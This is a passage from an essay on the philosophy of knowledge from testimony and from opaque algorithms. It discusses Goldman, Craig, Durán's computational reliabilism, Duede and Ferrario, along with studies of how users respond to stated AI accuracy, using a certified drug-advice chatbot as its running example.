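
He compares the hearer to someone drawing marbles from a jar of 90 red and 10 blue. Someone who inspects each marble first will tend to draw red ones, but so will someone wearing a blindfold.

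Step 2 rests on a social norm against lying. A person who lies tends to feel guilty, the person she deceived resents it and others disapprove, so she risks losing her reputation and her neighbours' help. Most people also internalize the norm and follow it even when they wouldn't be caught. This makes lying unusual, but honest people can still be wrong, and sincerity doesn't make someone an expert on drug interactions. Herbert also cites Mona Simion's argument that speakers generally follow a stricter norm of asserting only what they know. If she is right, this norm also rules out many honest errors, though not those of people who mistakenly think they know.

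Herbert has a second argument for readers who doubt that honesty is so common. Levine and colleagues recorded two students making six true statements and six deceptive ones, and edited the recordings into sequences that were 25%, 50% and 75% honest. Viewers judged more accurately as the proportion of honest statements rose. Herbert concludes that monitoring and blind trust both fail where lies are common, and that monitoring works only where honesty is common enough for blind trust to work too.

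That conclusion depends on the filter being weak. Suppose a hearer accepts 95% of true statements and blocks 90% of false ones (invented figures). If only half the statements she hears are true, about 90% of the beliefs she forms will be true, compared with 50% if she trusted blindly. Michaelian himself notes that a sensitive enough filter can make up for a poor source. Reliabilists could therefore require monitoring where sources are bad and good checks exist.

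A strict certificate is a filter of this kind. In the strict market, it raises the proportion of correct answers from about 70% to 83%. If a justified belief about medicine required a process that is right at least 80% of the time, users in that market would need the certificate. But the testing body does the filtering, and the user only has to look for the seal. Someone who follows the seal knowing nothing about it gets as many right answers as someone who has read the audit. So the challenge returns as an objection to the justified-link requirement. If only reliability matters, a reason to believe in the link adds nothing as long as the link holds and the user follows the right seal.

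### Replies to the challenge

Herbert argues that a better way of forming a belief need not be a necessary one, so monitoring is not required merely because it would make a reliable process more reliable. For example, Fatima asks Katya what she had for dinner three nights ago, and Katya remembers that it was pasta. It would be safer for Fatima to also check the journal where Katya records her meals, but if Katya knows the answer, Fatima can learn it from her without checking.

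One could close the gap between better and necessary by holding that a belief is justified only if it comes from the most reliable process available. Herbert calls this *reliability consequentialism*. It has the odd result that a process that is right 5% of the time could justify beliefs if all the others were right 3% of the time. Requiring the process to be reliable as well avoids that result but leaves another. If shops began to sell spectacles that made vision more accurate than normal eyesight, nobody could know anything by looking with the naked eye. Mental arithmetic would no longer give knowledge to anyone with a calculator in her pocket. By the same standard, a user could not be justified in trusting an excellent chatbot if a slightly better one was easily available.

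Virtue reliabilists require that a person be right because of her own ability, and monitoring looks like the relevant ability. Herbert replies that understanding what people say is also an ability, and that a hearer can be right because of that instead. This reply seems inadequate, because Polyanna understands lies as well as truths. Her understanding explains how she came to have a belief but not why it is true. When speakers are honest, their honesty explains why her belief is true. A virtue reliabilist would then have to decide whether a hearer can gain knowledge mainly through other people's efforts.

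Fricker's work suggests a different reply. For knowledge, she measures reliability by whether the hearer might easily have formed a false belief in the same way, rather than by the proportion of true beliefs. Someone who trusts everybody in a town where 90% of statements are honest could easily have met one of the liars. On this measure, this person needs a filter even though most of their beliefs are true, and Herbert's marbles do not show otherwise. But the standard is hard to meet, since the experiments on lying suggest that few hearers could catch every lie they might easily hear. Fricker herself ends by questioning whether knowledge from testimony always requires this kind of reliability.

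The remaining option is to look beyond reliability and say that Polyanna is irrational, even in an honest town, because she would ignore evidence against what people tell her. Herbert doesn't object, but points out that this adds an internalist condition to the theory. Michaelian, in *Metacognition and Endorsement*, makes a related distinction: a very reliable source makes a filter unnecessary for justification, but a person might still need one to form her beliefs in an intellectually virtuous way. A determined reliabilist can instead accept that Polyanna gains knowledge as long as she stays among honest people. Anyone who asks the user for more than a working signal needs a reason other than the number of true beliefs she ends up with.

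### Craig's good informant

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the philosopher Edward Craig asked why people have a concept of knowledge, and suggested that it began as a way of picking out good informants. An inquirer wants someone who is likely to be right about her question, but she also has to be able to tell who that is. A good informant therefore needs what Craig called an *indicator property*, which is a property that the inquirer can detect and that correlates with being right.

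A traveller who wants to know whether a mountain pass is open might ask a man with fresh snow on his boots. The snow is a good indicator because it is easy to see and people with snow on their boots have usually come from the pass. A certificate from a strict testing body would also be a good indicator. The free badge that any developer can download is just as easy to see, but it does not correlate with anything useful.

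For practical purposes, the inquirer doesn't seem to need to know why the property correlates with being right. A villager who has noticed for years that an old fisherman's weather forecasts come true is sensible to ask him, even if she has no idea how he makes them. But she does need some way of telling which properties to look for. If she asked the fisherman because she liked his hat, she would get the same forecast, but liking hats would not help her find the next good informant. So Craig's account fits the justified-link requirement better than the understanding requirement, at least for anyone who has to choose among sources. Knowing why the correlation holds would mainly help when it broke down, for instance if everyone in the village had snowy boots from clearing snow.

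Craig allowed that an informant might not be recognisable to the person asking. Other people will want to know things at other times and places, so the concept of a knower comes to apply to anyone who would be a good informant for somebody. A pharmacologist whom no patient has heard of still knows which drugs are safe together, but her knowledge doesn't help a patient who cannot tell her from a quack.

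### Two experts who disagree

Goldman takes up that patient's difficulty in its hardest form, where two people who both claim to be experts contradict each other. A default right to believe speakers is no help here, because the novice cannot believe both. She also has no opinions of her own in the field that she would trust enough to settle the matter. John Hardwig had argued in 1985 that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman answers that she can have reasons of another kind, namely reasons for thinking that one expert has better reasons than the other. He looks for them in five places:

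- the experts' arguments
- the agreement of other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

The arguments themselves are usually of little direct use to the novice. They depend on what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, whose truth only specialists can judge, and she can seldom tell how well the evidence supports the conclusion. But she may notice that one expert has an answer to every point, while the other never rebuts anything. Goldman thinks she can take this as a sign that the first expert knows more. From that, she infers who is probably right about the drugs.

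A quick and fluent reply may show mastery of the subject or only practice, and Goldman notes that well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are. He does not count mere debating skill as superiority, but to rule it out, the novice has to know whether a rebuttal answers the point, which often takes the expertise she lacks. If a quack meets every objection with a confident falsehood, he will seem to her to have won the debate.

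A novice who relies on a diploma or a seal needs a reason to trust the people who issued it. Goldman assumes that authorities award a degree or licence when trainees have mastered the methods those authorities consider fundamental and accept what the authorities regard as the basic facts of the field. A credential is therefore a sign that its holder agrees with the people who awarded it, which is valuable if they are competent. But a college of astrologers could examine its students just as strictly, and its diplomas would show only that the graduates had learned astrology. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's argument that the real expertise of mental health professionals is in serious doubt, even though the profession insists on credentials.

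Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. If one expert has a reason to mislead a novice and the other does not, she can prefer the second without knowing any pharmacology. Goldman reports a 1999 study of published analyses of new cancer drugs. Analyses funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions in 38% of cases, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. The gap is a reason for caution, but bias may not explain all of it, since companies may prefer to fund work on drugs they already expect to do well. Knowing the experts' interests also does not help the novice choose between them when both have something to gain. And if a whole field exaggerates its results to attract funding, she is unlikely to notice, and asking more members of the field will not help her.

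### When a second opinion adds nothing

It is tempting to side with the larger number of experts. Goldman's objection is that a guru with a thousand devoted followers gives a novice no more evidence than the guru alone. He proves this with conditional probabilities. Let H be the claim that the two drugs are safe together, and let X and Y stand for the facts that the first and second experts believe H. How strongly their agreement supports H depends on how much more likely it is if H is true than if H is false. This ratio is

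[P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)].

The first factor measures the evidence from the first expert alone. The second measures what the second expert adds. It is the probability that she agrees with him when he is right, divided by the probability that she agrees when he is wrong. If she believes whatever he believes, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and she adds no evidence. The factor is also 1 if she agrees with him only half the time but is just as likely to do so when he is wrong as when he is right.

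Suppose the novice starts with a 50% probability that the drugs are safe together, and that the first expert endorses 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones. His word raises the probability to 80%. How much further it rises depends on how the second expert came to agree (all the figures are invented):

| How the second expert forms her opinion | Chance that she agrees with him if H is true | Chance that she agrees with him if H is false | Probability of H when both believe it |
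|---|---|---|---|
| Copies him | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Follows him half the time, right or wrong | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Checks his reasoning | 95% | 60% | 86% |
| Investigates independently | 80% | 20% | 94% |

The third row shows that a second expert can be useful even if she starts from the first one's work, as long as she would sometimes catch his mistakes. The side with more people can also be less likely to be right. If three independent experts of this quality say the drugs are safe, and an equally good guru and his hundred followers say they are not, the probability that the drugs are safe is about 94%.

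A novice needs to know how the experts came to agree, and the experts may be the only ones who can tell her. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume the experts reached their views independently until she has evidence that they didn't. Goldman rejects this because people who work in the same field have often learned from the same teachers or colleagues, even if they have never influenced each other directly. Ten pharmacists who look up a drug interaction in the same database will give the same answer, even when the database is wrong. Goldman allows that scientists' habit of criticising one another can give a novice some reason to consider how many of them agree, particularly when nearly all of them do.

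### Checking an expert without expertise

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. To find out how often an expert was right, she has to know the right answers, which she lacks at first. Goldman argues that she can learn some of them later, because a question can be esoteric at one time and easy at another. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens.

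An astronomer who repeatedly makes such predictions correctly shows novices that she has a method they lack. Luck soon stops being a plausible explanation. Someone who guessed at random the date of one eclipse in each of three years would get all three right about once in 49 million attempts. Repairs can provide a similar check. A driver may not know why her car won't start, but she can tell whether it starts after the mechanic has worked on it.

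The people watching the eclipse need not know how the astronomer predicted it. Goldman says they can infer that she has some special information and some way of using it, though they presumably won't know what these are. They are justified in believing that the signal is linked to competence, even if they don't understand the link and no other expert has vouched for it. Their inference also differs from the bootstrapping discussed earlier, because they could have seen her prediction fail.

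Goldman extends this to experts whom nobody has tested directly. If some astronomers have proved themselves and go on to train others, their students probably have similar abilities, and the proven astronomers can also vouch for colleagues. A credential can then rest indirectly on successes that outsiders could check. The novice still has to consider that some experts teach better than others or set stricter standards for their students.

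Goldman admits that this gives no general method for choosing between experts. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Drug safety is also much harder to check than an eclipse. If a drug combination seriously harms one person in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that 100 people could take it without any of them being harmed, so the user and her friends could not learn from experience that the chatbot's answer was wrong. She would need records of many thousands of patients and a comparison with people who had not taken the two drugs together, and she would have to trust whoever collected them.

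Even a track record that a user can check for herself covers only past questions. If a source has often been right about common painkillers, she still has to decide whether that is good evidence that it will be right about a new cancer drug, and deciding that requires a pharmacist's expertise.

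## 2009 to 2026: beliefs based on opaque algorithms and chatbots

A patient may be unable to follow a pharmacologist's reasoning, but another pharmacologist can follow it and point out a mistake. With many computer programs, nobody can do this, not even the people who built them. The usual name for this problem, *epistemic opacity*, comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, and he repeated his definition in a 2009 paper. As Durán and Formanek (2018) explain in *Grounds for trust*, Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all.

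Opacity therefore depends on the person. A short program that prints a greeting is not opaque to someone who knows how the processor's circuits work, because she could justify each step, but a large simulation is opaque to everyone because nobody could check so many steps. Durán and Formanek treat the steps of a computation like the steps of an argument. If a person must be able to reach and check every step to be justified in believing the result, nobody is justified in believing the results of large simulations.

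Better programming won't remove the problem, because good programmers deliberately hide details from one another. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives the example of a program that displays blood test results. The programmer who writes the display does not need to know how another part of the program stores the numbers.

Humphreys attributed opacity to the need for speed. In a 2004 passage that Durán (2025) quotes in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, he imagined slowing a computation down until a person could examine each step. This explanation suits simulations better than neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots. Developers train a neural network on examples instead of writing out its rules. Anyone with access to a trained network can read the numbers inside it and, given enough time, check the arithmetic. But as Duede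 (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, they would still not learn what general rules the network follows, if it follows any.

A user may know exactly how a testing body chose its questions and marked the answers when it certified a chatbot, even though neither she nor the testers know how the chatbot arrived at those answers. The chatbot's opacity therefore doesn't prevent her from meeting the understanding requirement, because that requirement concerns the link between the certificate and competence.

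### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek answer the sceptical conclusion with *computational reliabilism*. On this view, a person is justified in believing the result of a simulation if the simulation is reliable, meaning that its results are mostly trustworthy. She need not survey its steps. The theory adapts Goldman's process reliabilism, with a computer program in place of eyesight or memory. Durán and Formanek also wanted to explain what allows scientists to call a simulation reliable when they cannot check it from the inside, and they named four sources:

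- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves the intended equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers find out whether models with different structures give the same result. One team, for example, compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, only one of which represented people individually.
- *A history of successes and failures.* Researchers keep techniques that have worked and drop or revise those that have not.
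- *Expert knowledge.* This is weak by itself, because one expert's judgment may be idiosyncratic.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the theory to algorithms in general, especially those that learn from data, and sorts a longer list of *reliability indicators* into three types. *Technical performance* includes accuracy, low error rates, benchmarking and careful handling of data. *Computer-based scientific practice* concerns how well the algorithm incorporates the concepts, theories and expertise of the relevant science. The *social construction of reliability* covers the debates, trials and replications through which communities accept or reject an algorithm and its outputs.

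He illustrates all three with BenevolentAI, a system that searches medical data for new uses of existing drugs. In 2020 a team led by Peter Richardson used it to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19. The system's search method had worked well elsewhere, which is an indicator of technical performance. It also drew on research papers and on models relating genes, diseases and drugs, so it had a basis in medical science. Other researchers objected that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as those that cause herpes and shingles. Richardson agreed that doctors should not give the drug to patients with weakened immune systems, and later laboratory tests supported his team's original proposal. Durán thinks the outputs needed this debate as well as the technical and scientific indicators.

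Some of these indicators *make* an algorithm reliable, while others are only evidence that it is. Careful data collection improves a medical chatbot even if no one outside the company knows about it. A high benchmark score does not improve the chatbot, but a user may learn something about the chatbot from it. An indicator can serve as a reliability signal for her only if she can observe it, and most of those on Durán's list are visible only to developers and scientists.

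### Does anyone have to identify the indicators?

Durán has given more than one account of what justifies believing an algorithm's output. According to *Beyond transparency*, a person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm's outputs are true most of the time, and its developers must have used diverse indicators in building and maintaining it. These conditions all concern the algorithm and its history, so the user need not know about any of them.

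Under this definition, a user who trusts the free green badge that any developer can download is justified if she happens to open a competent chatbot, while a careful user who has read the audit is unjustified if her certified chatbot is one of the incompetent ones. The second result depends on a reliability threshold well above one half, because incompetent chatbots in the invented example were right 60% of the time, which is still "most of the time". The definition comes closest to requiring tracking, but it requires only that the chatbot be reliable, not that any signal pick out reliable chatbots.

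It also omits the requirement that the user have no defeater. Suppose she has read the false newspaper story that the testing body sells its certificates. The words "if and only if" imply that she is still justified in believing the chatbot if it is reliable. Under Goldman's 1979 theory, she probably would not be justified, because she could think about the story and give up her belief.

Yet in the same chapter Durán writes that computational reliabilism gives people justification "by identifying" methods, metrics and expertise outside the algorithm. Durán had put it more strongly in an unpublished 2023 manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, which says that people have justification for believing an output "when we have identified the appropriate reliability indicators". If each user has to do the identifying, the user with the green badge is no longer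 justified. She must recognise some mark as a sign of reliability, presumably on good grounds, and the mark must be an appropriate indicator. That amounts to the justified-link requirement together with tracking, but not the explicit-inference requirement, since she could identify the indicator once and never reason from it again.

"We" could also mean the scientific community, in which case pharmacologists might identify the indicators for everyone. This is more realistic, but a patient who has never heard of their work seems no better off than before, and if she has heard of it, she depends on their testimony.

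Durán and Formanek (2018) take a third position. They object that process reliabilism does not require anyone to justify the methods behind a reliable process, and so cannot explain why scientists take such trouble over verification. They propose two steps. First, a person can know something simply by relying on a reliable simulation. Second, a researcher who thinks that a particular verification procedure is reliable must "adduce reasons for it". Researchers must therefore meet the justified-link requirement and also be able to state their reasons, like the speaker in Sellars's theory. A user who has never thought about verification takes only the first step, so she does not have to give reasons.

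Justifying trust in one procedure may require relying on another. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may depend on a random-number generator, and if the generator is faulty, so are the results. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of reliable processes ends, so the metareliability problem arises again.

Alston's distinction between being justified and ascertaining that one is justified could reconcile the three accounts. A reliable algorithm would make the belief justified, and people would find out that the algorithm is reliable by identifying indicators. This would also answer the complaint about verification. A process reliabilist can accept that scientists verify their simulations to find out how reliable they are, without making verification a condition of justification. But then the indicators would not justify the user's belief,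 and Durán presents the search for them as a central difference between his theory and Goldman's.

### The face classifier

His main example makes it harder to treat the indicators as optional. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had convictions or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of performance. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it got only about 48% right, so its first result did not seem to come from memorising quirks of the photographs. They also announced a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals.

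Durán takes the score to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly. But the score is the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It gives the chance that the network would rank a randomly chosen "criminal" photograph above a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. The share of faces it classifies correctly depends on the chosen cut-off. Durán's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because he holds that Wu and Zhang would be unjustified in believing, from facial traits alone, that someone is a criminal, however accurate the network was.

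Durán gives several reasons. Developers can produce a high score by choosing the data and adjusting the network's settings. The network also uses nothing that psychologists, sociologists and lawyers know about crime, and what counts as a crime varies with law and society. Finally, the score comes from the network's own operation, and he thinks it is circular to justify its outputs by appeal to the functions that produced them. This last reason is weak if the test photographs were new to the network and had independent labels, because the network could then have scored badly and was not marking its own answers, as a chatbot might.

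Durán also compares the network with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but misrepresented how they move. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. Someone who used Ptolemy's tables only to find Mars in the sky could be justified in believing the positions they listed, although she would be wrong to conclude that Mars circles the Earth. Similarly, a high score might justify beliefs about individual photographs without justifying a law about criminal faces.

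A different reason for doubt is available to any reliabilist. Suppose that the network flags 90% of people with convictions and 10% of people without (invented rates). Among the photographs in the study, about 85% of those it flagged would then show people who really were wanted or convicted. In a town where 2% of adults have convictions, the figure would be only

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 16%.

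The network would still classify 90% of the town's faces correctly, mostly by labelling them "non-criminal". Yet a police officer who believed a "criminal" label would usually be wrong. Whether the network counts as reliable depends on which outputs and which people we include.

But suppose the network's verdicts of "criminal" were right 95% of the time wherever anyone used it. *Beyond transparency* defines reliable outputs as mostly true ones, so this network's outputs would be reliable. Durán's definition also mentions diverse indicators, so he could treat theory and debate as further conditions and deny that the beliefs are justified. But then the indicators would do more than help people find reliable algorithms, and two algorithms equally likely to be right could differ in whether they justify belief. Or he could say that no network built like this would stay accurate, and he does doubt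 that it would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs. That answer would keep his theory reliabilist, and the score would be insufficient because it is a poor signal of reliability.

In another of his cases, an accurate output could have misled its users. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted patients' risk from pneumonia and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically correct, but patients with asthma had received different care. Doctors assumed that the prediction compared patients who received the same care, so they could have falsely concluded that patients with asthma needed less care. A user therefore needs to know what a system is predicting, however much she knows about its reliability.

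### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys argued in 2020 that a sufficiently serious error could give people grounds to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, because the quality of its outputs matters as well as their number. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot gets 990 of 1,000 drug questions right, but one of its ten mistakes is to call a lethal combination safe. That mistake could be such an error, even though it hardly changes the chatbot's success rate.

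Durán takes the problem seriously and cites real cases. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996 because its software, reused from Ariane 4, could not store a number as large as the new rocket's speed required. A system called NarxCare flagged a patient as misusing drugs because it counted her pets' prescriptions, which were in her name.

His reply distinguishes several situations. If the error does not recur when someone runs the algorithm again under similar conditions, it may be bad luck, and people can keep treating the algorithm as reliable. If conditions have changed, they should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or somebody adapts the algorithm. Face recognition, for example, may work well until everyone starts wearing masks. If nobody had thought to check for something, such as prescriptions for pets, the relevant community has to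 notice and debate the omission.

These conditions are more useful to experts than to patients. A patient can ask the chatbot her question again, but if it calls the lethal combination safe both times, she will probably take the second answer as confirmation. The repetition would show her a systematic error only if she already knew the answer was wrong.

Durán also adds an *anti-defeat clause*. A person may keep relying on an indicator unless a better one is "epistemically available" to her and would lead her to give up the belief. This adds the no-defeater demand missing from his definition, and much as in Goldman's theory, its strength depends on what counts as "available". Presumably a leaflet in the packet is available to the user but an article in a journal she has never heard of is not. Once she has the better indicator, Durán requires her to evaluate it and possibly adopt it. She can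 hardly do that without some idea of what makes one sign of reliability better than another, so she comes close to meeting the justified-link requirement.

He suspects that Humphreys's standard is too high for any theory to meet, since every algorithm makes errors and some will be serious. Reliabilists can also say that the seriousness of an error mainly affects what a person should *do*. The user might be justified in believing two drugs are safe together and still be foolish to take them without first calling a pharmacist.

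### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede assumes that scientists who use deep learning can be justified in trusting the large neural networks it produces, and he asks what justifies them. He considers track records, instruments and experts, and concludes that none of these familiar grounds justifies that trust.

A good track record on tests may not be enough to justify trusting a network. Developers normally test a trained network on data they held back from training. A good score shows that the network can handle examples it hasn't seen, but those examples come from the same source as the training data. Networks that score equally well on them can behave very differently in use, and developers can't tell which will do well by looking at the numbers inside them. Rare cases make this worse. Hardly anybody asks about any given unusual combination of drugs, but there are so many of these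 combinations that together they could make up a large share of the questions.

Duede divides instruments into two kinds. The first kind, such as thermometers and Geiger counters, works because a physical process connects the readings with the world. Seventeenth-century astronomers were justified in trusting their telescopes even though they could not explain how the lenses magnified. Once people have found the conditions in which such an instrument works, physics ensures that it keeps working in them. A neural network has no such connection with what it describes, since its output depends only on its input and on what it learned in training. The second kind, such as simulations, carries out a procedure that people designed from known principles, and scientists trust it because they know those principles and where they apply. Scientists know what arithmetic a neural network performs, but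 not what principles underlie it, if there are any.

Duede's example of trust in experts is a physicist who believes a theorem because a respected mathematician has proved it and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. The physicist can't judge the proof, but her trust is sound because somebody has judged it. Even if a neural network also had reasons for its outputs, nobody could inspect them, so trust in the network couldn't rest, even indirectly, on somebody having judged them. Some techniques estimate which parts of an input influenced the output, but Duede objects that they only show how the network responds to changes in the input, whereas scientists don't have to guess a colleague's reasons from how she would answer other questions.

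A chatbot can also give an explanation for its answer, and a pharmacist can judge whether the explanation is good. If it is, she has a reason to accept the answer that does not depend on the chatbot's reliability. She still hasn't learned how the chatbot reached the answer, and a layperson who can't judge the explanation gains little from it.

Duede concludes that trust in deep learning needs a new kind of basis, and he thinks experiments on the networks themselves are a promising start. Because he argues by elimination, he leaves the new basis rather undefined. He also shows only that each familiar ground for trust fails by itself, while Durán combines several. And Goldman's eclipse-watchers seem justified in trusting an astronomer on her record alone. However, an eclipse prediction resembles earlier ones more closely than a question about a new drug resembles old questions.

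An externalist can make a more basic reply. Duede asks what justifies scientists in believing that a network is *reliable*. Under the definition in *Beyond transparency*, a person can be justified in believing the output without a justified belief that the network is reliable, so Duede's puzzle arises only for those who accept something like the justified-link requirement. For them, the telescope example suggests that people can do without understanding where a stable physical process keeps a signal accurate. No such process ensures that a chatbot that did well on last year's questions will do well on a new one, so its user has more reason than Galileo had to want to know why the signal works.

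### Assessing a source reliably

A user who chose a competent chatbot by coin toss could satisfy Durán's definition. Ferrario, in the 2023 workshop paper *Through the Sands of Time*, applies the reliability requirement instead to how the user assesses the system. He distinguishes a system's *actual* trustworthiness, which developers measure during design and which is generally unknown once the system is in use, from its *perceived* trustworthiness, which is how far a user thinks it deserves trust. Because trust comes in degrees, he replaces belief with *credence*, a degree of confidence. On his account, a user's credence is justified if and only if it results from a way of assessing systems that mostly produces credences matching the systems' actual trustworthiness.

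Someone who gives every chatbot the same high confidence therefore has an unjustified credence even when the chatbot she is using is excellent. Ferrario's condition resembles Goldman's 1986 condition that people acquire their methods in a reliable way. The theory is still externalist, because the user's way of assessing systems must be reliable but she need not know that it is. The user who trusts the blue badge may meet the condition, since her badge is an excellent sign of competence. Of the five demands, the condition is closest to tracking, applied to the user's whole way of judging systems.

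How demanding Ferrario's condition is depends on whether a user's confidence has to match the reliability of certified chatbots as a group or that of the individual chatbot. In the example's strict market, certified chatbots are right 83% of the time on average, so a user who is 83% confident in each of them is right about the group. But each one is right either 95% or 60% of the time, so her confidence never matches the reliability of an individual chatbot. A good certificate is all she needs if Ferrario means the group, but if he means the individual system, no certificate could be enough, and she would need a way to tell certified chatbots apart.

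Ferrario also criticises the version of computational reliabilism that Durán and Jongsma applied to medicine. They called a system reliable if it tends to give results that are worthy of trust. He objects that this is circular unless they say independently what makes a result worthy of trust. Durán's later definition partly answers the objection by replacing trustworthiness with truth, though he counts an output as true if it is adequate for its purpose. Somebody must then also judge whether 83% is adequate for a decision about drugs.

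### Morality, accountability and reflection

The other main objections do not depend on how often an algorithm is right. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020), Andrew Smart and colleagues suggest that people who use machine learning mostly accept reliabilism without saying so. They argue that when the decision to use a system needs *moral* justification, the system's reliability cannot supply it, and people have to build sound human procedures around its outputs.

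Durán and Jongsma can accept most of this. In their view, computational reliabilism justifies a doctor in believing a medical system's results, but she must still deliberate about what to do, considering the patient's autonomy and her own responsibility. The objection then applies to her action and not her belief, as long as the two are separate. Some philosophers think they are not, because a person needs more evidence to know something when a mistake would be worse for her. If they are right, and the same holds for justification, an 83% chance that two drugs are safe together might justify a pharmacology student in believing they are safe when she answers an exercise, but not a patient who is about to take them.

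Inkeri Koskinen objects in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2023) that the usual explanation of why scientists may depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check does not extend to AI systems. Many philosophers hold that this dependence requires trust, which is appropriate only towards agents whom others can hold accountable. AI systems are not such agents, but scientists depend on them just as blindly.

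An externalist can reply that people also depend on thermometers, which nobody holds to account. Duede partly supports this reply, since he thinks the reasoning behind an expert's claim justifies believing it, and the expert's trustworthiness is a separate matter. The people responsible for every chatbot, including its developers and the testing body, can also be held accountable. But part of Koskinen's worry remains. When a chatbot calls a lethal combination safe and nobody can find out why, a court or a newspaper can blame the testers for an inadequate test, but nobody can explain the error as a careless colleague could explain theirs. A user who knows that a testing body would lose its licence for certifying bad systems also has some evidence that its certificate is a reliable sign of competence, because the penalty gives the body a reason to be strict.

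*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (December 2025) examines what happens to a society whose members rely on chatbots for most of their thinking. A reliable chatbot can pass on truths that people have justified elsewhere, but only those who understand why a claim is true, or at least assess their sources consistently, have what the paper calls reflective knowledge. According to the paper, widespread reliance on chatbots may weaken people's standards, their motive to understand, and eventually their ability to carry out their professional and civic duties.

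The warning could be true even if every user were justified every time, just as a person who takes taxis everywhere can arrive safely on every trip and still become unfit. Externalists can therefore agree with Sosa that reflective knowledge is valuable, but deny that a patient needs it to have a justified belief about how two drugs interact. They still shouldn't dismiss the warning, because their own standard depends on people who understand the subject. If the pharmacists who write and mark the test for a certificate lost the habit of checking drug interactions for themselves, the certificate would gradually stop being a reliable sign of competence, and its users would lose their justification without noticing.

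One could also require that a user have access to the basis of each output. Duede reports that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has urged people to avoid opaque systems when the stakes are high. Others would keep such systems and add a second program to explain them. Durán and Jongsma object that users need a reason to trust the second program too. Suppose its explanation is that a skin-cancer classifier relied on the size, shape and colour of a mole. The explanation is plausible, but if the doctor cannot inspect the second program either, she needs some further reason to believe it. This is a good objection to explanatory programs, but it doesn't apply to a system simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules, which is the kind Rudin would prefer.

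It also does not apply when the "basis" is evidence about the world. If the chatbot links to the official leaflet for one of the drugs, and the leaflet lists the other drug as safe to take with it, the user can rely on the leaflet. She no longer depends on the chatbot for the answer, though she still depends on whoever wrote the leaflet. An externalist can welcome such links as a further check and still deny that every justified user needs one. The links help least with the questions people most need a chatbot for, such as one about five drugs and a kidney condition, where no single leaflet contains the answer and a layperson could not combine the leaflets herself.

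## 2016 to 2026: how users respond to scores, labels and stated confidence

A link to an official leaflet helps only the users who open it. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026), fewer than 1% of people who get one of Google's AI-written search summaries click on a link to check it. This matters if justification depends on the whole process behind a belief, because the user is part of that process. The test behind a certificate affects how often certified chatbots are right, but the user's own accuracy also depends on which answers she accepts.

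Suppose (with invented figures) that a certified chatbot gets 83 of 100 drug questions right. If a user accepts every answer, 83% of the beliefs she forms from them will be true. If she rejects ten of the right answers and ten of the 17 wrong ones, she will form 80 beliefs, and 73 of them, or 91%, will be true. But if she accepts only answers that sound confident, and 40 of these are right and 15 are wrong, 73% of the beliefs she forms will be true.

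Experiments can therefore measure two effects of a signal. *Reliance* is how often people follow the system. *Discrimination* is how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones, measured by how much more often they accept the right ones. A signal can increase reliance without improving discrimination.

### Telling users how accurate a system is

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) told people that an automated aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was actually 75% reliable. Participants used the aid while doing two tasks at once, over two days in one experiment and four in another. At first they expected the reliability they had been told. After the first day, those told 90% judged the aid's reliability about correctly, but those told 60% underestimated it until the end. Yet the groups differed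 little in how they used the aid. If people had been reasoning from their beliefs about its reliability, the group told 60% should have used it noticeably less.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports experiments in which a model's stated accuracy changed how often people switched to its predictions. The 1,994 participants predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Each made a prediction, saw the model's and could then switch. Some got no information about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. All of them saw the same model predictions. Participants who read 90% or 95% switched more often than the rest, and a bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

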